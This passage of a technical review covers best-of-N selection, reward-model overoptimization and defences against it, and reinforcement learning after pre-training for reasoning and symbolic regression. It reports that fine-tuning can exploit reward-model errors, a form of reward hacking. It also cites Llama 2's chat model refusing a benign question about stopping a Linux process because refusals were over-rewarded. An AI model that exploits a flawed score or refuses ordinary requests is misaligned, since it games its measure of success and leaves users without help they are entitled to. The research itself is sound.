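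They also state a theorem that $V(N)$ has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. Suppose outputs are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good output 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and 95% with 3,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that $V(N)$ has no more turning points than $Q$, a weaker result that allows for such cases.

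Whether random error in the score makes outputs worse depends on how the errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, very large errors are so rare that a higher score still indicates a better output, and quality under best-of-N never falls as N grows. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error, and quality eventually returns to the base model's average. If the errors vary more for bad outputs than for good ones, even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random.

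### How often does quality decline?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and served as proxies. For best-of-N, the true score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta_R\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

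where KL is the divergence from the base model and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta_R$ depend on the proxy. The true score therefore peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta_R)$ and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better true scores.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stand-in of 70 billion weights and studied the effect of data more closely. The highest attainable gain rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The paper's theory implies the allowed KL divergence should grow with $\log M$. For best-of-N, the divergence is about $\log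 N - 1$, so the useful number of samples grows roughly as a power of the amount of data.

Both studies measure how well one reward model imitates another. Gui and colleagues instead used tasks with checkable answers, and declines were rare. They tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per problem, and found declines only in programming. In a separate test, they used each of four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy did not clearly decline with any of the models when the input included the question. Without the question, accuracy with one model peaked at four samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. These tests cannot rule out declines with more samples, because a defect that affects only the top 0.01% of outputs would hardly ever appear among 256.

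### Mismatch within reward models

Lambert and Calandra describe three places where training on human preferences can go wrong. They consider fine-tuning a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which requires keeping the reward model, the fine-tuned model and the evaluations in line with each other.

- Between the reward model and the fine-tuned model, developers often assume that a rising reward means a better model. Fine-tuning may instead exploit the reward model's mistakes.
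- Between the reward model and the evaluations, the preference data may not reflect what users need. Reward models typically agree with only 60% to 75% of the human preferences held out from their training.
- Between the fine-tuned model and the evaluations, a gain in reward may not appear in other tests, and the tests themselves may not match how people use the model.

One example is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), apparently because refusals had earned too much reward.

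Using a score to select outputs at inference time has the same weaknesses as using it for fine-tuning. A score that usually agrees with preferences can still select poor outputs, because agreement is averaged over ordinary pairs of outputs, while selection depends on the highest-scoring ones. In a simulation by Gui and colleagues, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but best-of-N performance still declined.

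### Finding the right number of samples

If a decline begins at some number of samples, the simplest defence is to stop there. HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates this point in advance:

1. The base model writes a set of outputs. The proxy scores them, and so does a more reliable judge that would take too much computation for everyday use.
2. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles, which gives an estimate of $Q(u)$.
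3. It finds the N at which the slope of $V(N)$ is zero, by solving

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

If $V(N)$ has several turning points, the solution could be the wrong peak or even a low point.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, the randomised version described earlier, and a new method called Best-of-Poisson. This method draws a random number of outputs, equal to one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean $\mu$, and returns the one with the highest score. Since $\mu$ can be any positive number, it allows finer control than N. If percentiles serve as the score, Best-of-Poisson also comes very close to the ideal distribution described earlier. For the same average percentile, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal distribution's. It therefore optimises the proxy efficiently, but does not protect against a bad one. In the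 experiments, the true quality of its outputs rose and fell much like that of best-of-N.

One experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers corrupted the proxy so that, among the top 5% of summaries, better ones got lower scores. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-N got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

A more realistic experiment used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Quality fell more when a quarter of the training labels were random or when there was less training data. In some runs, it fell from the first extra sample, so it was best not to select at all. In runs where quality peaked, tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak and then stayed almost level as the number of samples grew. Best-of-N reached the same peak with the right N, so most of the benefit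 comes from choosing the right number of samples.

Gui and colleagues tested a similar defence on separate data. On half of the problems, they checked whether the four highest-scoring of 32 responses were worse than average. If so, they set a limit on N and measured its effect on the other half. The check reliably predicted where a limit would help, but no better than the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy.

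Both methods need outputs whose true quality is known. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) avoids this requirement by examining the distribution of the scores. It selects greedily when extreme scores are rare and more cautiously when they are common. But the scores alone can't show whether the top outputs are good.

For equations and programs, users can hold out some data rows or tests and use them to choose among candidates. Otte and colleagues use held-out rows in a similar way during training. Holding out rows leaves fewer for fitting, and held-out data become unreliable as a check if the search uses them too often. Suppose each wrong program has an independent 50% chance of passing each of ten held-out tests. About one in 1,000 will pass them all, so a search through 10,000 wrong programs will find about ten that do. The final check therefore needs data that played no part in the selection.

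### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how much damage an imperfect score can do. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error on the base model's outputs. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as probable as it was under the base model, so the mean squared error on the chosen outputs is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. For scores between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this leads to the bound

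$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The shortfall is measured against some better model, and $C$ is how many times more probable that model's outputs are, on average, under it than under the base model. As the number of samples $N$ grows, the first term falls because good outputs become more likely to appear, while the second rises because selection magnifies the score's errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing.

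Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits this magnification directly. It aims for the distribution

$$q(y) = p(y)\, \max\left(0, \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the proxy score, $\beta$ controls the caution, and $c$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate $c$. It then goes through the outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to $\max(0, r(y) - c)$, and returns the first one it accepts.

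This distribution is the best choice under a χ² divergence penalty, which averages the squared change in each output's probability relative to the base model. It therefore penalises large increases more heavily than the KL divergence. Under the χ² penalty, an output's probability rises in proportion to its score, rather than exponentially as it does under the KL penalty.

In the earlier example, the pessimistic distribution with $\beta = 0.03$ returns a good output 98.7% of the time and a flawed one 1.3% of the time. The ideal distribution under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ returns a good output 84% of the time and a flawed one 2.3% of the time. If the flawed outputs scored 2 instead of 1, the pessimistic distribution would return a flawed output 4.6% of the time, and the KL-based distribution would do so 99.8% of the time.

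Huang and colleagues proved that, with the right $\beta$, the shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and that no method can guarantee a better rate. The bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra samples cannot lower quality below the guaranteed level. Best-of-N can have a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best N. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $C$ close to 1, that is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 under the first bound.

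In practice, the method helps mainly when the reward model is weak. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K word problems with 8,192 samples. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | Pessimistic selection | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 | 12.1 |
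| Armo-RM (7B) | 12.4 | 13.1 |

The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ but did not tune N for best-of-N. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a user doesn't usually know.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), a later paper with one author in common, defends best-of-N. It measures success by the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen output to one from the base model, and measures the reward model's error by how often it ranks two outputs wrongly. Under these measures, best-of-N with the right N is optimal, and the χ² method can be much worse. Too many samples still lower the win rate, but another penalty for moving away from the base model prevents this. Whether best-of-N is good enough therefore depends partly on whether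 the user cares how much better an output is, or only that it is better.

### Several scores and constraints

Combining several reward models can reduce errors that they do not share. Suppose three models each overrate a certain kind of flawed output 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the system uses the lowest of the three scores, it overrates such an output only 0.1% of the time. But reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and Lambert and Calandra cite evidence that combining them only partly prevents over-optimisation. Combining models also means scoring every output several times.

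If the score omits something, a second score can measure it. LARA, the method that Chittepu and colleagues developed for safe answers, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It ranks answers by

$$r_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, c(y)$$

where $c(y)$ is now the predicted harm. For example, an answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 beats one with a reward of 1.6 and no cost if $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, it loses by 1.4 to 1.6.

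The user sets a limit on the average cost instead of choosing $\lambda$ by hand. LARA draws several answers to each prompt in a small set and uses them to estimate the average cost of the ideal distribution for different values of $\lambda$. This cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the smallest value that meets the limit.

For a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, this value was 0.6. With best-of-N, answers exceeded the limit at smaller values, and at larger values they met it but were less helpful than necessary. With $\lambda = 0$, separate reward and cost models rated the answers as highly harmful. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing $\lambda$ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Their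 explanation is plausible, but the size of the safety gain remains uncertain.

The limit also applies only to the average, so it can still allow a few very harmful answers. The cost model is itself learned, so selection may favour harmful answers that it wrongly scores as safe.

### When the base model's probabilities protect against a bad score

Staying close to the base model helps when bad outputs with high scores are rare. If the base model produces such outputs with a total probability of one in a million, best-of-100 sampling returns one at most 0.01% of the time, however high their scores.

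With a KL penalty, the size of the scoring error also matters. Suppose a flawed output is $R$ times less probable than a good one under the base model. The flawed output becomes more probable than the good one once its score is higher by more than $\beta \ln R$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that is 100 times less probable needs a score advantage of 0.46, and one that is a million times less probable needs 1.38. The required advantage grows slowly with $R$, and a score with no upper limit can exceed it.

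The base model's probabilities give little protection against errors that the model makes often. If it regularly writes overlong equations or harmful answers, the first few samples will include plenty of them, and a score that favours them will rank them highest.

Keeping the model close to the base model does not make the score more accurate either. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, it had the same effect as stopping reinforcement learning earlier. At any given distance from the base model, true quality was no better than without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

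The same penalty also holds back correct equations with unfamiliar structures, which may be as improbable under the base model as flawed outputs.

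## Is it better to train the model on the goal itself?

Feedback during generation leaves the weights unchanged, so every new query needs its own search. Developers can instead train the model to make good outputs more probable, usually by reinforcement learning after next-token training. This can greatly improve a model's typical output with little extra training, but only if the base model already produces some good outputs. Selection is still needed after this training. The main equation model trained this way still generates about a thousand candidates per table and selects among them by score.

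### Training on a score for the whole output

In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues trained recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, to translate subtitles, caption images and write headlines for news articles. They scored translations and captions with BLEU, and headlines with ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the output.

Neither score is differentiable, so they used a policy gradient:

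$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the average score. The model generates an output, and training makes that output more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below. The score only weights the update, so training doesn't need its gradient. The same formula gives the ordinary token-level update if we replace the model's output with the reference and set the weight to 1.

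This method failed when the networks started from random weights. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a random network almost never produces text that gets a useful score. MIXER therefore begins with token-level training and gradually switches to the policy gradient. For a 15-word headline, it might first apply the token-level loss to the first 12 words and the policy gradient to the last three, then move to the first nine and the last six, and continue until the policy gradient covers every word. Mixing the two losses without this schedule also failed.

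The table shows the results with greedy decoding. "Mixed prefixes" refers to the simpler fix for exposure bias, mixing the model's own predictions into the training input.

| | Token-level loss | Mixed prefixes | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

In translation, mixed prefixes alone produced most of the gain, which suggests that exposure bias was the main problem there. In headline generation, mixed prefixes did not help, and only training on the score did. On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding beat the other methods even when those methods used beam search, and it was at least ten times faster than beam search with a beam of size 10. Beam search also improved MIXER's outputs.

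The gains depended on the score used in training. Token-level training produced headlines with a BLEU score of 8.2. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.3, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.8, even though both scores measure overlap with the reference.

### Why a little reinforcement learning can be enough

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where the effect is extreme. The input is 50 bits, and the model must output their parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Some training examples give only the answer, while others write out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on up to all 50.

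A small transformer trained on data with step-by-step solutions in a quarter of the examples was still at chance under greedy decoding after more than 12 million training sequences. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% within a few updates.

The transformer had learned the step-by-step method during next-token training. It used the method in about a quarter of its samples, the same proportion as in the training data, and got those right. It guessed in the rest, because computing the parity of 50 bits in one step is very hard to learn.

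Greedy decoding hid this ability. Let $p$ be the share of step-by-step solutions. Every such solution begins with the first bit, and so do half of the guesses, so the first bit is the most probable opening token. The model then either continues with a solution, with overall probability $p$, or stops after that bit, with overall probability $(1-p)/2$. If $p$ is below one third, stopping is more probable, so greedy decoding gives the first bit as its answer, which is right half the time.

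STaR, the simplest reinforcement learning method they tested, has the model write answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with the ordinary token-level loss. This keeps all the step-by-step solutions but only half of the guesses. If $p$ was 25%, it rises to 0.25 / 0.625, or 40%. That is above one third, so greedy decoding now writes out the steps and is always right. Each round doubles the odds of a step-by-step solution, so even if $p$ starts at 1%, six rounds are enough to raise it above one third. The researchers proved a version of this result for autoregressive linear models.

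This process also explains why answers get longer during reinforcement learning. Long answers are right more often, so they make up a growing share of what the model trains on.

After reinforcement learning, a single answer from the model is enough, but a user could have recovered the same ability from the original model by taking a majority vote over many samples. Each sample is right 62.5% of the time, so a vote over 101 samples would be right more than 99% of the time.

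However, reinforcement learning can't make up for what next-token training has failed to teach. In GPT-2 models trained from scratch to multiply 5-digit numbers, reinforcement learning quickly raised greedy accuracy from near zero. With 7-digit numbers, only a tenth of the examples included worked solutions. None of three models learned from those solutions during next-token training, and reinforcement learning then failed.

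### Rewarding fit and small size

RASR, the equation model of Otte and colleagues, applies this two-stage recipe to symbolic regression. The first stage is ordinary token-level training on about 62 million synthetic tables, each used at most once. The second stage ignores the reference equations and repeats these steps:

1. The model writes 128 equations for a table.
2. An optimiser fits each equation's constants to some of the rows.
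3. The remaining rows determine the fit score, $1/(1 + \text{NRMSE})$, where NRMSE is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of $y$.
4. The reward is the fit score minus $\lambda$ times the number of nodes, with both quantities standardised within the group of 128.
5. Training makes the equations with high rewards more probable and the others less probable.

Each equation is scored on separate rows from those used to fit its constants, so fitting noise in the fitting rows doesn't improve its score. TPSR instead scores equations on the same rows that the search fits. Dividing by the standard deviation also avoids the weakness that can lead TPSR to favour a constant formula.

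The update is a form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the other outputs for the same input. An output's weight in the update, called its advantage, is normally

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

RASR returns the best of many candidates, so Otte and colleagues use a risk-sensitive version that concentrates on the highest rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\text{mean}(e^{\eta r})} - 1\right)$$

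with $\eta = 4$. For a group of four equations, the two versions give these advantages:

| Reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Risk-sensitive | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.71 |

Ordinary GRPO neither raises nor lowers the probability of the two average equations. The risk-sensitive version lowers it almost as strongly as it lowers the probability of the worst equation. In practice the two versions performed about equally well, and Otte and colleagues do not claim that theirs is better with large numbers of candidates.

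The main test was the black-box track of SRBench 2.0, a recent version of the standard benchmark, with 12 data sets, most of them real. The main measure was the error gap, the percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method on that data set. For the model with 94 million weights, the second stage reduced the average gap from 10.0% to 7.4% and the average equation size from 37.4 to 27.5 nodes. The time per data set fell from 762 to 133 seconds, mainly because shorter equations take less time to refine. RASR had the best average rank of 28 methods, including genetic programming systems such as Operon and PySR.

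The results were mixed on equations from known laws. RASR reached an R² above 0.999 in 99.3% of runs on the Strogatz problems, compared with 86.4% for Operon. On the Feynman problems, RASR reached that threshold in 78.9% of runs and Operon in 85.2%. RASR did worst on Feynman laws with six or more variables, at 22.1%.

### How much comes from the new training data?

RASR also uses new synthetic data. Its tables have correlated and irrelevant columns, and most contain noise, whereas earlier equation models trained on clean tables with independent columns. Its generator also chooses constants that give each operator sensible inputs, which keeps exponentials from becoming extremely large, for example. To separate the effect of the new data from that of reinforcement learning, Otte and colleagues trained smaller models with 24 million weights on both kinds of data. The table gives the average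 error gap before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24M | Older style | 26.6% | 18.3% |
| 24M | New | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 94M | New | 10.0% | 7.4% |

The new data made a larger difference than reinforcement learning. A small model trained on the new data had about half the error gap of one trained on older data with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning partly compensated for the weakness of the older data, but it did not reduce the small model's gap when the new data were used.

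The larger model's improvement is harder to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, that model was slightly worse than the small one, and Otte and colleagues caution that averages over 12 data sets are uncertain. The reductions in equation size and time are more reliable because they were almost the same for both models. The small model's equations shrank from 39.3 to 28.5 nodes, and its time fell from 646 to 131 seconds.

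On separate validation tables, reinforcement learning improved typical equations far more than the best ones. The average R² of a single candidate rose from slightly below 0 to about 0.55, and the average equation size halved. The R² of the best of 256 candidates rose only from 0.75 to 0.77. The main benefit is therefore that the model needs fewer attempts to find a good equation.

RASR still relies on feedback after generation, and its results improve steadily with more candidates, up to the 1,024 generated for each table. Without constant fitting, the 24M model's error gap rose from 9.5% to 28.3%, a larger effect than reinforcement learning had on any of the three models.

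TPSR was among the baselines but did poorly. The best of the other pre-trained equation models ranked 18th and 19th, which puts TPSR 20th or lower. It failed in 11 of 30 runs on each of the two largest data sets. These failures alone can't explain its rank, because it had none on the other ten data sets.

The ranking doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than tree search, since RASR and TPSR also differ in their base models, training data and number of candidates. A direct test would run tree search on RASR's base model, without the reinforcement learning. Otte and colleagues chose plain sampling partly because a long search for equations that fit the given rows may overfit when the rows are few or noisy.

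### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, mostly using mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 samples. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

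Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 hard GSM8K problems that the base model answered correctly at least once. The same pattern appears in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap between them.

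Training was far from perfect even at making the model use its existing abilities more reliably. With each of six common algorithms, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) remained more than 40 points below the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

Karan and Du's sampler also supports this view, because it nearly matched reinforcement learning on single answers without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* also reports a much higher pass@N for the sampler. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved under greedy decoding only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but more of the improvement came from better answer formatting.

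The limit arises partly because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. This matters less for equations, because some poor equations still fit better than others.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this limit. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find those the model could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary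 reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

The new solutions came from a teacher, so this result is compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues. In their experiments too, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples.

Reinforcement learning may also extend a model's abilities without a teacher. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it improves the separate steps of a task, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the long problem in 21% of attempts. The base model could already do each step, but finding the full solution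 by sampling from it would have been impractical.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as new. In the multiplication experiments, samples from the base model already contained correct solutions, but the rise in greedy accuracy from near zero still looks like a new ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model has good coverage, which is consistent with most of the experiments.

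Yue and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion weights and did not test whether a model given much longer reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

### Changing the loss from the start

Reinforcement learning depends on the base model's probabilities, so another option is to change how pre-training shapes them. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts by rewriting the token-level loss as a policy gradient for a single token. If the model gives the reference token a probability $\pi$, the ordinary update is the same as one in which the model samples a token and receives a reward of $1/\pi$ for the reference token and 0 for any other. A less probable reference token is sampled less often, but its reward is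 proportionally larger, so the two effects cancel.

They then change these rewards. One change multiplies the ordinary update by

$$w = \pi^{\,1 - (1-\pi)^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary loss. A negative $\gamma$ strengthens the update and makes the model more confident, while a positive $\gamma$ leaves its probabilities more spread out. At $\pi = 0.5$, for example, $w$ is 1.14 for $\gamma = -0.25$ and 0.82 for $\gamma = 0.5$. A second change gives a small negative reward to every wrong token outside the model's 100 most probable ones, which suppresses unlikely tokens without penalizing plausible alternatives.

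Wu and colleagues found that models with less varied outputs benefited more from reinforcement learning, even though more varied outputs might be expected to help by increasing exploration. They pre-trained models with up to 20 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, continued with another 100 billion that contained more reasoning, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Models with $\gamma = -0.25$ ended up better than those with $\gamma = 0.5$ on average accuracy, majority voting and pass@64. The models that began with more varied outputs lost that variety early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter. Penalising unlikely tokens also helped, most clearly in a model with 10 billion weights.

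These results seem to conflict with the fine-tuning experiments on MATH, where growing confidence lowered pass@N. The model in those experiments became overconfident through repeated passes over a small dataset, whereas confidence learned from 500 billion tokens of varied text is more likely to be justified. The benefit also seems to require a larger model. For a model with 1 billion weights, the average benchmark score after pre-training was 31.4 for $\gamma = -0.25$, 31.6 for the ordinary loss and 31.1 for $\gamma = 0.5$.

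Unlike the losses built for pass@N, these changes are not derived from how people will use the outputs. They may give reinforcement learning a better starting point, but they still reward only the reference token, so they do not remove the mismatch with the task goal.

### Choosing between training and search

Training is worthwhile when many queries share a goal. RASR's second stage took about 14 hours on four GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours, and saved 629 seconds of fitting time per data set. If a second of fitting time is counted as equal to a second on one GPU, the time saved matches the training time after about 320 data sets. For a single table, a search is a better use of computation unless a trained model is already available.

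Search makes it easier to change the goal than training does. A TPSR user who wants shorter equations changes one number before the next query. Otte and colleagues trained three separate versions of their larger model with different size penalties, and the equations from these versions averaged 27, 18 and 10 nodes. Users can still choose among a version's candidate equations by size, but a version trained to produce long equations may produce few good short ones. Training also has an advantage, because the version with the strongest penalty produces short equations from the start and took only 26 seconds per data set.

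Access to the model can determine the choice between training and feedback during generation. Training requires the weights, or a provider that offers reinforcement learning as a service. Token-level search needs next-token probabilities. Best-of-N and written feedback need only finished outputs, so they work with almost any commercial model.

The choice between training and search also depends on the score. Training can use scores that require reference outputs, as MIXER did with BLEU, because developers have references for their training examples. But if a score turns out to be flawed, a search can switch to a corrected one immediately, while a model trained on the flawed score has to be retrained.

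Search and training both depend on the base model. A search can keep sampling on one hard problem until a good output appears, but what it finds does not help with the next problem. With training, improvements on easier problems can carry over to harder ones, though the model learns little from problems on which every attempt fails.

Combining training with search is often best, but training can remove some of the variety that search needs. If a program can check the answers and there is enough computation for hundreds of samples, the results of Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model may solve more problems than the trained one. The trained model is the better choice when the user can't check the answers or can generate only a few. In RASR, training did not hurt search on average, since the best of 256 candidates also improved slightly. Otte and colleagues did not measure whether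 training made the model less likely to write equations with unfamiliar structures, which search already has the most trouble finding.
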